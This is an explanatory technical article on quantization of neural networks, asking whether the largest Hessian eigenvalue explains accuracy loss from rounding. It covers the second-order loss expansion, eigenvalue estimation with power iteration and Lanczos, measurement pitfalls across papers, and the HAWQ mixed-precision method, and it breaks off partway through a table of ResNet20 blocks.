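# The top Hessian eigenvalue as an explanation of accuracy loss in quantized neural networks

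## Curvature, rounding and the accuracy of a network

Quantization compresses a neural network by replacing the numbers inside it with values from a small fixed set, so that each takes fewer bits to store. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel et al., 2021), an introduction to the subject from Qualcomm, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for those numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplications by a factor of 16. Quantization also reduces accuracy. At full precision, MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, correctly labels 71.72% of the test photographs in the ImageNet benchmark. When Nagel and colleagues rounded its weights in the simplest way, accuracy fell to 71.16% at 8 bits, 64.48% at 6 bits and 0.59% at 4 bits.

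A common explanation for accuracy drops like these is the shape of the error surface. Training brings a network to the bottom of a valley in this surface, and rounding its weights pushes it a little way up the side. The steeper the side, the more the error rises. The usual measure of steepness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives with respect to the weights.

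### Loss and accuracy

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. There may be millions or billions of them, written together as a single vector, w. The loss, L(w), is the average penalty for wrong outputs over a dataset. For classifiers and language models, the penalty is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network gave the right answer the highest probability.

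Cross-entropy loss changes whenever the probability of the correct label changes, but accuracy changes only when the network's top answer does. Suppose a network choosing between two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 before quantization and 0.6 after. Its answer is still correct, so accuracy is unchanged, but the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

Real models behave much like this. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, rounded the language model Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics. Accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7%. Yet turning the rounded model's next-token probabilities back into the original ones would have meant moving 56% of the probability mass. (That figure measures distance from the original model, which is not the same thing as a rise in loss.)

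Individual answers can also change while overall accuracy barely does. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantization schemes and found accuracy within 2 points of the original, although up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Answers flipped mostly where the two leading options were close in probability. Wrong answers tend to have these narrow margins, so they change more readily than right ones, and enough of them become correct to offset the right answers that become wrong.

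The quantization gap is the rise in loss, or the fall in accuracy, that quantization causes. Papers on language models often report it as a change in perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood and therefore follows the loss directly. Curvature is a property of the loss, so it can explain a fall in accuracy only by first explaining a rise in loss, and loss and accuracy are only loosely linked.

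### Minima, saddle points and the Hessian

The gradient, g, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. When every slope is zero, the network may be at a minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, or at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

A zero gradient does not show how steep a function is nearby. *HAWQ* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method that uses curvature to set the number of bits for each part of a network, illustrates this with the parabola ½ax². Its slope at x = 0 is zero for any a, but the larger a is, the faster the curve climbs on either side. The second derivative, which here equals a, measures this.

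A loss with more than one weight has a second derivative for every pair of weights, and the Hessian, H, is the square table that holds them. One example in *HAWQ-V2* (2019), the successor to that method, is the two-weight loss 100x² + y². Its Hessian has the rows (200, 0) and (0, 2). The surface is a long narrow trough, steep along x, with curvature 200, and shallow along y, with curvature 2. The x and y directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the two curvatures are its eigenvalues. The top eigenvalue, written λmax, is 200, and the sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace, is 202. For the loss 100x² + 99y², the top eigenvalue is still 200, but the trace is 398.

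The steep direction rarely lines up with a single weight. Turning the same trough by 45 degrees gives 50.5x² + 99xy + 50.5y², whose Hessian has rows (101, 99) and (99, 101). The eigenvalues are still 200 and 2, but the steep direction now moves both weights together, and the shallow one moves them in opposite directions. The diagonal still gives the trace, 101 + 101 = 202, but it no longer shows λmax.

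At a minimum of the loss, no Hessian eigenvalue is negative. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in some direction, as at the saddle point of 100x² − y², where the eigenvalues are 200 and −2. The full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. In this literature, a "sharp" minimum usually means one with a large λmax.

### What a rounding error does to the loss

Let δ be the rounding error, that is, the quantized weights minus the original ones, taken as one vector. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss from quantities at the old weights:

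L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The term gᵀδ is the slope multiplied by the step, and ½δᵀHδ is the contribution of curvature. *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (Choi, El-Khamy and Lee, 2016) applied this expansion to quantization by treating δ as the rounding error. It dropped the gradient term because the gradient is zero at a minimum, and ignored terms beyond second order on the assumption that the loss is close to quadratic there. This leaves half the curvature times the squared error.

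If the parabola has a = 200 and rounding moves the weight by 0.05 from its minimum, the loss rises by ½ × 200 × 0.05² = 0.25. If a = 2, the same rounding error raises the loss by 0.0025, a hundredth as much. The intuition behind blaming sharp minima is that the same rounding error raises the loss more when the curvature is higher.

With two weights, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. In the turned trough, an error of +0.05 on both weights points along the steep direction and raises the loss by 0.5, while an error of +0.05 on one weight and −0.05 on the other raises it by 0.005. The largest eigenvalue sets an upper limit on the quadratic term for an error of a given length, but it doesn't determine how close a real rounding error comes to that limit.

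Nagel and colleagues found the same thing in a real network. They rounded the first layer of ResNet18, another image classifier, to 4 bits in 100 different random ways, and the quadratic term correlated clearly with the resulting accuracy. Rounding every weight in that layer to its nearest allowed value gave 52.29% accuracy on ImageNet. Rounding each weight up or down to make the quadratic term small gave 68.62%, against 69.68% for the unrounded network. The Hessian and the bit width were the same for both methods. So the expansion can remain valid at 4 bits, at least for one layer; the same calculation for all layers at once was computationally infeasible.

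### When the gradient term can go

Most methods drop the gradient term on the assumption that training has converged. *Align, Then Correct* (2026), a paper on very low-bit language models, describes this assumption as standard in the field. But training usually stops before the gradient is exactly zero, and *VisionMX* (2026), which concerns image models, warns that pretraining alone does not guarantee a zero gradient. Using a fine grid does not justify dropping the term either. *BARQ* (2026) bounds the error of the expansion by a constant times the cube of the length of δ, and points out that a small δ shrinks this remainder without removing the gradient term. As δ gets smaller, the gradient term shrinks more slowly than the quadratic one, so its relative weight grows.

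Whether the gradient term matters in practice seems to depend on the method. GPTQ, a widely used way of quantizing language models, rounds a layer's weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. Zheng, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed in *First-Order Error Matters* that these adjustments move the remaining weights away from their trained values, to a point where the gradient is no longer negligible. Adding a gradient correction to GPTQ at 3 bits raised Llama3-70B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 51.7% to 74.9%, compared with 78.6% at full precision. By contrast, *C-PTQ* (2026), which quantizes models that handle both images and text by rescaling their channels, found negligible benefit in keeping the term. The two results need not conflict, because GPTQ itself creates most of the gradient that Zheng and colleagues correct for.

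### The grid and its step size

The most common scheme is uniform quantization, in which the allowed values form an evenly spaced grid with step size s. To quantize a weight, one divides it by s, rounds to the nearest integer, replaces any integer outside the permitted range with the nearest end of that range, and multiplies by s.

A signed 4-bit integer runs from −8 to 7. With s = 0.125 the grid covers −1 to 0.875. A weight of 0.30 becomes 2.4 steps, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.25, an error of −0.05. No weight inside the grid can move by more than half a step, here 0.0625. A weight of 1.2 lies outside, so it lands on 0.875, and its error of −0.325 is a clipping error. (The vector δ contains errors of both sorts.)

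The step size follows from the number of bits. As Rakka, Fouda and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed-Precision Neural Networks*, give it, s is the width of the clipping range divided by 2ᵇ − 1, where b is the number of bits. If weights fall evenly between grid values, the average squared rounding error is s²/12. For the range from −1 to 0.875 that gives:

| Bits | Grid values | Step size | Average squared error |
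|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0074 | 0.0000045 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.268 | 0.0060 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.033 |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and so roughly quadruples the squared error. The factor is very close to four at high precision and rises at low precision, to about 4.6 when going from 4 bits to 3 and 5.4 from 3 to 2. If the Hessian stays fixed and the errors have no preferred direction, the quadratic term grows at the same rate. The bound on the terms the expansion omits grows faster, by a factor of about eight for each doubling of the step. The approximation is therefore safest at 8 bits, where there is usually little lost accuracy to explain.

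The clipping range is also a choice. A wide range avoids clipping but makes the rounding step larger, so a few outlying weights can increase the rounding error of all the others. MobileNetV2's 0.59% accuracy at 4 bits came from a range wide enough to include every weight. Accuracy rose to 13.77% when Nagel and colleagues chose the range to minimize squared error, and to 27.17% when they also gave each output channel its own range. The trained network and its curvature were the same in all three tests, and only δ changed.

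### Quantizing after training and during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a finished network without retraining it on its task, but the methods can still be quite sophisticated. Nagel and colleagues combined rescaled layers, carefully chosen rounding and other techniques to get MobileNetV2 to 69.21% accuracy with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8). Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from an input.

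During quantization-aware training (QAT), the network keeps a full-precision copy of its weights, called the latent weights, and rounds them each time it processes data. The loss is computed on the quantized network, so training can adapt to the rounding. But rounding is a step function, whose derivative is zero on every step and undefined at every jump, so ordinary gradient descent would get no signal. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator (STE), which treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the gradient passes unchanged for values inside the clipping range and is zero for values outside it.

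On the grid with step 0.125, the latent weight 0.30 from the earlier example is rounded to 0.25 for the forward pass. If the gradient at 0.25 is −1 and the learning rate is 0.02, the update moves the latent weight to 0.32. This is past the midpoint at 0.3125, so the next forward pass uses 0.375. With a learning rate of 0.005, the latent weight would move only to 0.305 and the quantized weight would stay at 0.25, but the latent weight would keep the small step, since its purpose is to accumulate such steps. The estimator is still crude, and Song and colleagues note that at very low precision, weights near a midpoint can flip back and forth between neighbouring values.

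QAT needs far more training data and computing time than PTQ, but it works in settings where simple rounding fails. With both weights and activations at 4 bits (W4A4), Nagel and colleagues report accuracies of 68.32% for ResNet18 and 66.43% for MobileNetV2.

### Three views of what curvature explains

Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy loss from quantization can be explained by curvature. One view is that λmax explains the loss, and Dong and colleagues therefore expected the layers with the largest eigenvalues to be the most sensitive to rounding. Another is that the rest of the spectrum matters more, which is why *HAWQ-V2* ranks layers by the average of all their eigenvalues. A third is that curvature at any single point is not enough. Li, Ma and Cui (2026) argue in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* that the loss can be almost flat around the trained weights but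 rise steeply a little further out, where the rounded weights lie.

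## How the top eigenvalue is computed and reported for a quantized network

All three views depend on the eigenvalues of a matrix that is far too large to store. In BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, a single encoder layer has about 7 million weights, so its Hessian has 7 million rows and 7 million columns and would fill 196 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry. Software can still find the top eigenvalue without building the matrix, because this only requires multiplying the Hessian by vectors. In *Q-BERT*, Shen, Dong and colleagues (2019) call it a common misconception that the Hessian's size makes second-order information impractical to compute.

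### Hessian-vector products

Backpropagation computes the gradient g of the loss by working backwards through every operation in the network. Running it twice gives the product of the Hessian H and a vector v. The first pass computes g and records the operations that produced it. The second pass starts from the single number gᵀv and computes its gradient with respect to the weights. Because v is fixed, this gradient is exactly Hv.

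The turned trough from earlier, 50.5x² + 99xy + 50.5y², has the gradient g = (101x + 99y, 99x + 101y). With v = (1, 0), gᵀv is 101x + 99y, and its gradient is (101, 99), the first column of the Hessian.

*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports that each Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as one gradient backpropagation. The paper introduced an open-source library of the same name, which uses these products to compute top eigenvalues, traces and whole spectra. Many later measurements come from this library.

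### Power iteration

Power iteration starts from a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies again. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the vector gradually aligns with the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue. At every step, the estimate of the top eigenvalue is vᵀHv, the curvature along the current vector v.

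For the turned trough, the starting vector (1, 0) gives a first estimate of 101. Multiplying it by the Hessian gives (101, 99), which raises the estimate to 199.98. After a second multiplication, the estimate is within 0.00001 of the true value, 200.

Convergence is this fast because the second eigenvalue is only a hundredth of the first. Each step multiplies the part of the vector outside the top eigenvector's direction by |λ₂/λ₁| relative to the part along it, and multiplies the error in the eigenvalue by roughly the square of that ratio. With eigenvalues of 200 and 2, the error falls by a factor of 10,000 per step. With 200 and 190, it falls by only about 10% per step, so reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes about 67 steps.

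Slow convergence can also make the algorithm stop too early. Yao and Gholami's PyHessian allows 100 steps by default and stops sooner if two successive estimates differ by less than 0.1% (in its main source file, *hessian.py*). This rule measures how fast the estimate is changing, not how far it is from the true eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 200 and 190 and a starting vector halfway between the two eigenvectors, the code stops at the twelfth Hessian-vector product and returns 197.4, which is 1.3% too low. An error of this size is harmless when two models' top eigenvalues differ severalfold, as they often do in this literature, but not when they differ by a few percent.

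curvlinops' *Eigenvalues*, a documentation page for another Python library, compares power iteration with a better solver, SciPy's eigsh routine, on a toy network. The SciPy routine found the three leading eigenvalues more accurately and used 21 Hessian-vector products, compared with 72 for power iteration.

### Negative eigenvalues

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. Suppose a Hessian has only two eigenvalues, 3 and −5, and the iteration starts from an equal mix of their eigenvectors. The first four estimates are −1, −2.88, −4.08 and −4.64, and they converge to −5, even though λmax is 3. This can't happen at a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative. At a saddle point, the method may return the most negative curvature instead of the most positive.

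Eigenvalues of 5 and −5 are even worse. Multiplying by the Hessian stretches both parts of the vector equally, so the estimate stays at its starting value, which could be anything between −5 and 5. Because the estimate doesn't change, it meets the stopping rule and is accepted.

One remedy is to run power iteration again on the shifted matrix H + 5I, whose eigenvalues are 8 and 0 instead of 3 and −5. Power iteration then finds 8, and subtracting 5 gives the correct λmax of 3. The shift adds almost no computation, because (H + 5I)v is Hv + 5v.

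The Hessian of a trained network can have negative eigenvalues. Shen and colleagues found very large negative ones in a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and concluded that training had not reached a minimum. On three other tasks, the top eigenvalue was positive. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found positive and negative eigenvalues in similar proportions during quantization-aware training of language models. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) reports that negative eigenvalues are frequent in scientific models, especially when data is scarce. For networks like these, power iteration may return a negative eigenvalue, so its sign should be checked before it is treated as λmax.

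### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

Researchers use stochastic Lanczos quadrature to estimate the full spectrum. It too starts with a random vector of length 1, q₁, and computes Hq₁. It records the curvature α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, then subtracts the part of Hq₁ that lies along q₁. The length of the remainder is β₁, and rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives q₂. The next step computes Hq₂, records α₂, removes the parts along q₁ and q₂, and so on.

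After k steps, the α values go on the diagonal of a small k-by-k matrix, the β values go just above and below the diagonal, and every other entry is zero. A standard routine quickly finds the eigenvalues of this matrix. As k grows, the largest and smallest of them soon approach the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H, including their signs, so this method finds both the 3 and the −5.

The small matrix also gives an estimate of how H's eigenvalues are distributed. For each eigenvector of the small matrix, the square of the first entry measures how much of q₁ lies along the corresponding directions of H. Because a random q₁ is, on average, spread evenly over all the eigenvectors of H, this square estimates the share of H's eigenvalues that lie near that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Averaging over several random starts makes the estimate less noisy.

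In the turned trough, taking q₁ = (1, 0) gives α₁ = 101, a remainder of (0, 99), β₁ = 99, q₂ = (0, 1) and α₂ = 101. The small matrix is then the Hessian itself. Its eigenvalues are 200 and 2, and each correctly gets a weight of one half.

By default, *hessian.py* runs 100 steps from one random start, which produces at most 100 points to represent the millions of eigenvalues of a real network. These points approximate the outer eigenvalues well but the crowded middle only coarsely. Li, Liu and colleagues used 200 starts of 100 steps each, or 20,000 Hessian-vector products, and counted every eigenvalue between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero.

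Memory can be a limit as well. PyHessian stores every q and keeps them at right angles to one another, which for a billion weights and 100 steps takes 400 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. The procedure in *WinQ* uses only the two latest vectors at each step. This is far cheaper, but numerical error can then produce spurious repeated copies of the large eigenvalues. (The trace needs neither procedure: Hutchinson's method estimates it by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors.)

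### Which Hessian?

Computing the top Hessian eigenvalue assumes that the loss has useful second derivatives, but a quantized network's loss doesn't have them. In quantization-aware training, the loss depends on the latent weights only through their rounded values. For example, the smooth loss 100(w − 0.30)² for a single weight w has curvature 200. If w is rounded to a grid with step 0.125, every latent weight between 0.1875 and 0.3125 rounds to 0.25 and gives the same loss, 0.25. Just above 0.3125, the weight rounds to 0.375 and the loss jumps to 0.5625.

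The loss is flat between the jumps, so its exact gradient there is zero, as *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) points out. The true Hessian with respect to the latent weights is therefore also zero, except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist.

Papers nonetheless report large eigenvalues for quantized networks. *MEC-Quant* (2025), which presents a method of quantization-aware training, gives a top eigenvalue of 155.73 for its W2A2 network and 520.24 for one that used LSQ, a standard method that learns the step size. Such figures have to be the curvature of something other than the stepped loss, and there are three candidates:

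- **The smooth loss at the latent weights, H(w).** One switches rounding off and differentiates as usual. This is the Hessian in the Taylor expansion for post-training quantization, where the "latent" weights are simply the original ones. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured it on full-precision language models with 160 million parameters.
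- **The smooth loss at the quantized weights, H(Q(w)).** One copies the rounded values into an ordinary network and differentiates there, which gives the curvature around the weights that users will actually run. *Hessian-aware Quantized Node Embeddings for Recommendation* (2023) likewise takes second derivatives with respect to quantized values, in that case the numbers that represent users and items in a recommender system.
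- **A second derivative through the straight-through estimator.** One leaves rounding on and backpropagates twice, treating it as the identity both times.

The smooth loss can have different curvature at the latent and quantized weights. For example, the loss w⁴ has second derivative 12w², which is 1.08 at a latent weight of 0.30 and 0.75 at its rounded value of 0.25. In a 2-bit Llama language model, Li, Liu and colleagues found a largest absolute eigenvalue of 1.64 at the latent weights and 2.05 at the quantized ones. Each figure has a spread of 0.5, so the difference may be noise.

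The straight-through second derivative equals H(Q(w)) if no weight is clipped, the step size is fixed and activations keep full precision. The quantized weight is w + δ, where w is the latent weight and δ is the rounding error, and the estimator in effect treats δ as a constant. Differentiating L(w + δ) twice then gives the Hessian of the smooth loss at the quantized point. For w⁴ the result is again 0.75.

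Clipping can lower the top eigenvalue of the straight-through Hessian without changing the curvature of the smooth loss at the quantized weights. *Sharpness-Aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Cai and Zhuang, 2021) uses the version of the straight-through estimator that gives clipped weights no gradient, which also sets their rows and columns in this Hessian to zero. If the second weight in the turned trough is clipped, the rows (101, 99) and (99, 101) become (101, 0) and (0, 0), and the top eigenvalue drops from 200 to 101.

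Learned step sizes add rows and columns to the Hessian. A whole layer, or a large part of one, shares a step size s, so changing s moves many weights at once. The rounding error is s times r, where r lists each weight's error in steps, from −½ to ½. Under the straight-through estimator, the second derivative of the loss with respect to s is rᵀHr. For a layer of 1.2 million weights with evenly spread errors, the squared length of r is about 100,000, so a curvature of 0.01 in the direction of r gives a second derivative of about 1,000. The top eigenvalue can't be smaller than any diagonal entry, so counting s as a parameter could raise it greatly. Some methods scale down the gradient of s, which reduces the effect. Li, Liu and colleagues included learned step sizes when they compared latent and quantized weights.

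**Activation rounding** flattens the loss even when the Hessian is evaluated at the quantized weights, H(Q(w)), because a small enough change in a weight leaves every rounded activation unchanged. One option is to switch activation rounding off, but this turns a W2A2 network into one with 2-bit weights and full-precision activations. Another is to apply the straight-through estimator to the activations too, which treats their rounding errors as constants. The two options generally give different eigenvalues. When *HAWQ-V2* chooses the number of bits for activations, it differentiates with respect to the activations themselves, which produces a different matrix.

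### Reading a logarithm

Eigenvalues vary so much that papers often plot or tabulate their logarithms. Dong and colleagues found that they differ by orders of magnitude between blocks of the same network. The base-10 logarithms of 14,564 and 676, for example, are 4.16 and 2.83.

Differences on this logarithmic scale correspond to ratios between eigenvalues, so the gap of 1.33 means that one eigenvalue is about 21.5 times the other. The eigenvalue falls by 95% when its logarithm falls from 4.16 to 2.83, a drop of only 32%. An error bar of ±0.3 means a factor of two in either direction.

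A paper that reports the logarithm of the top eigenvalue has to state the base. A log eigenvalue of 2.83 means an eigenvalue of about 676 in base 10, 17 in base e, and 7 in base 2. The difference between two log eigenvalues also depends on the base, though their ratio doesn't.

A paper that averages the logarithms of eigenvalues across runs will report a different value from one that takes the logarithm of the average. If two runs give eigenvalues of 10 and 1,000, their base-10 logarithms average 2, which corresponds to the geometric mean of 100, whereas the ordinary mean is 505. Either mean may be a reasonable summary, but the gap between them grows with the spread between runs.

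A logarithmic scale can't show zero or negative values. (A negative logarithm only means that the eigenvalue is between 0 and 1.) Chen and colleagues report Hessian traces for two models of molecular properties across ten prediction targets. The 20 traces range from −8,610.65 to 281.47, and 10 are negative, so a logarithmic plot would omit half of them. Plotting absolute values would keep all 20 but would make the trace of −8,610.65 look like the sharpest minimum, even though a negative trace means that the network isn't at a minimum.

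### Why figures from different papers rarely compare

Even with the same point, sign and scale, two papers can get different numbers from the same weights. These are some of the settings in use:

| Source | Network | Data | Weights covered | Value reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Full-precision ResNets | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Whole network or one stage | Signed spectrum and trace |
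| Shen and colleagues | Full-precision BERT | 10% of the training set, ten times | One encoder layer | Absolute mean plus standard deviation |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | Full-precision 160M language model | 100 held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens | Whole network | Top eigenvalue from power iteration |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 1B Llama in 1- to 4-bit training | 200,000 training tokens | Transformer layers, with step sizes | Largest absolute eigenvalue |

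The two language-model studies use almost the same amount of text, but one uses training data and the other held-out data. A model fits its training data more closely, so the two Hessians need not match.

The amount of data also matters. Shen and colleagues estimated λmax ten times for one BERT layer on SQuAD. The estimates had a mean of around 1.0 and a variance above 61.6, which is a standard deviation of nearly 8, even though each used about 9,000 examples. Shen and colleagues therefore ranked layers by the absolute mean plus the standard deviation, which is sensible for spotting unstable layers but does not estimate λmax.

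Small batches also push the estimate upwards on average. If one batch has a Hessian with diagonal (200, 0) and another has (0, 200), each has a top eigenvalue of 200, but the Hessian of the combined data has diagonal (100, 100) and a top eigenvalue of 100. In general, the average of the batches' top eigenvalues is never less than the top eigenvalue of their average Hessian, and is usually greater. PyHessian avoids this bias when given a full dataset, because it averages the Hessian-vector products before estimating the eigenvalue, but it also accepts a single batch.

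Changing the loss can change the curvature even when the weights stay the same. *It's All In the Teacher* (2022) compared cross-entropy with KL divergence, a measure of how far a network's output probabilities are from those of a teacher network. The Hessian trace was much smaller for KL divergence across four image classifiers and two datasets. The scale of the loss also matters, since summing it over 9,000 examples instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by 9,000.

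Batch normalization, which many image classifiers use to standardize their activations, has two modes. In training mode, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, which change with the weights, so the second derivatives include that dependence. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages, which are constant. PyHessian always switches to evaluation mode. For a quantized network, it also matters when the averages were stored, since averages from before rounding may not match the activations after it.

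A top eigenvalue measured on one layer can't be compared directly with one measured on a whole network, because the network's top eigenvalue is always at least as large as that of any of its layers. In the turned trough, for example, the curvature along each weight alone is 101, but the top eigenvalue for the two weights together is 200.

Finally, papers differ in which quantity they report and what they call it. If a Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −5, λmax is 3, PyHessian's power iteration returns −5, and the largest absolute eigenvalue is 5. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) uses the spectral norm, which is also 5. The term "mean eigenvalue" is ambiguous too. *MEC-Quant* reports means of 18.7 and 61.65 alongside its two top eigenvalues. If 18.7 were the mean over all the eigenvalues of a network with even a million weights, the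 trace would be 18.7 million, whereas Yao and colleagues found a trace of about 2,000 for a full-precision ResNet32. The mean probably covers only a few of the largest eigenvalues, in which case its value depends on how many the software computed.

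## The argument that high curvature explains the loss from rounding

On this view, the number of bits determines how far rounding moves the weights, and the top eigenvalue determines how much the loss can rise over that distance.

### The bound

Take the eigenvectors of the Hessian, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Any rounding error δ is a sum of pieces along these eigenvectors, with lengths c₁, c₂ and so on. Multiplying by the Hessian stretches each piece by its own eigenvalue, so

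δᵀHδ = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

No eigenvalue is larger than λmax, so putting λmax in place of each one can only increase the sum. The squares c₁² + c₂² + … add up to ‖δ‖², the squared length of the error. At a minimum, where the gradient term vanishes, the rise in loss therefore satisfies

ΔL ≤ ½ λmax ‖δ‖²

In the turned trough, an error of 0.05 on each weight has a squared length of 0.005, so the bound is 0.5. The loss rises by the full 0.5 when the two errors have the same sign, but by only 0.005 when they have opposite signs.

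The bound depends on three assumptions:

- **The gradient is zero.** Xia, Pang and Deng (2025), in *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated*, make this assumption, as most methods do. If the gradient isn't zero, the bound needs an extra term, the length of the gradient times the length of δ.
- **The loss is quadratic all the way from the original weights to the rounded ones.** If it steepens along the way, the true rise can exceed the bound.
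- **The Hessian covers everything that rounding changes.** For a network with rounded activations, Xia and colleagues put the errors in weights and activations into one vector and use the Hessian for both.

In their paper on *HERO*, a training method that penalizes large Hessian eigenvalues, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used the bound to calculate how much error a network can tolerate. If the gradient is zero and the network has n weights, the loss rises by at most c as long as no weight moves by more than √(2c/(nλmax)). Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so the step can be up to twice this limit.

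The formula for the step size is extremely cautious because it allows for the case where every weight moves by half a step and all of those moves line up along the direction of highest curvature. With 10 million weights, a λmax of 100 and a permitted rise in loss of 0.1, it gives a step of 0.000028. Covering the range from −1 to 1 at that step size would take 17 bits per weight, whereas networks usually work well at 8.

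But even a loose bound can support the view, provided the loss from rounding is about the same percentage of the worst case in every layer or network being compared. If it were always 1%, say, λmax‖δ‖² would still rank them correctly. *HeRo-Q* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound this way, restating it for language models.

### Removing a bit at fixed curvature

At fixed curvature, the bound is proportional to the squared rounding error, which roughly quadruples with each bit removed. A network with a quarter of the curvature therefore has the same bound with about one fewer bit.

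Dong and colleagues computed λmax‖δ‖² at five precisions for three blocks (each a single layer or a few consecutive layers) of ResNet20, a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. In the block with the highest values, the product was 0.29 at 8 bits, 84.8 at 4 bits, 392 at 3 bits and 2,056 at 2 bits. It grew by a factor of 4.6 from 4 bits to 3 and by a factor of 5.2 from 3 bits to 2, close to the 4.6 and 5.4 expected from the step sizes.

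The figures use the same eigenvalue at every precision, so they confirm how the error grows but not how the loss grows. As predictions of the loss, they would be far too large. Half of 84.8 would be a rise in loss of about 42, but a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

### Describing a flat region in fewer bits

Dong and colleagues motivated their method with a different argument, from the theory of minimum description length. This theory favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied it to the weights of a network in the 1990s, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They considered the largest box around the trained weights, with sides parallel to the weight axes, inside which the error stays below some tolerance. Each weight has to be stated to a precision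 of half the box's width along that weight's axis. The number of bits for the whole network is the sum of the negative logarithms of these half-widths.

For the parabola ½ax² and a tolerance of 0.25, the half-width is 0.05 if a = 200 and 0.5 if a = 2. With the flatter parabola, x can be stored ten times less precisely, which saves log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Each fourfold increase in curvature again requires one more bit.

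However, the sum runs over every weight. In a network with a million weights that don't interact, quadrupling the curvature of the steepest one adds a single bit to the total. Quadrupling all of them adds a million bits. λmax rises by the same factor in both cases. So the argument does favour flat regions, but it gives no special role to the top eigenvalue. (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were also after something else: they wanted simple networks that don't overfit.)

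*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) objects to the use of curvature itself. The classical theory assumes that different weight values always produce different outputs, which is false for neural networks. For example, if the loss for two weights x and y is 100x², y has no effect and needs no bits. If both weights mattered, the number of bits needed to stay within a tolerance ε would grow as log₂(1/ε), and their curvatures would only add a constant. With y free, the number grows half as fast. For a small enough tolerance, free directions therefore matter more than curvature.

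Urdshals and colleagues use the local learning coefficient to measure how quickly the region of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerated rise in loss gets smaller. They rounded Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and looked for the smallest number of grid values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, this number grew linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). But the theory applies to tolerances close to zero, and a rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by 1.65. The constant that depends on curvature could still matter at that tolerance.

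### HAWQ

HAWQ, the method of Dong and colleagues, made λmax a practical tool for mixed-precision quantization, in which each block gets its own number of bits. Eleven blocks with five possible precisions each already give 49 million combinations, too many to try, so HAWQ ranks the blocks by curvature instead.

The method first runs power iteration on each block to get its top eigenvalue, λᵢ, which takes about as much computation as 20 gradient backpropagations per block. It then treats the block's Hessian as λᵢ times the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. With this simplification, the bound becomes an equality.

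Next it computes Sᵢ = λᵢ/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of weights in the block, and gives more bits to blocks with a higher Sᵢ. This only ranks the blocks, so someone still has to choose the number of bits for each one.

Finally, HAWQ retrains the rounded network one block at a time, in descending order of Ωᵢ = λᵢ‖Q(Wᵢ) − Wᵢ‖², where Wᵢ is the block's weights and Q(Wᵢ) is their rounded values. Ωᵢ is twice the bound for that block. The reasoning is that retraining a block with a large Ωᵢ can affect the others so much that any earlier retraining of them is wasted.

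In Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the second block had a top Hessian eigenvalue of 581.9 and the last block 0.7. Dong and colleagues also moved each block's weights along its top eigenvector and found that the loss rose faster in blocks with larger eigenvalues. This checks the eigenvalues but doesn't test the effect of rounding, which moves the weights in a different direction.

Dividing by nᵢ has a large effect on the ranking. These are six of the eleven blocks of ResNet20, with Sᵢ worked out from the eigenvalues and sizes that Dong and colleagues published:

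| Block | λᵢ | Weights | Sᵢ | Bits for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 432 | 0.0044 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 4,610 | 0.0017 | 6 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 4,610 | 0.0032 | 8 |
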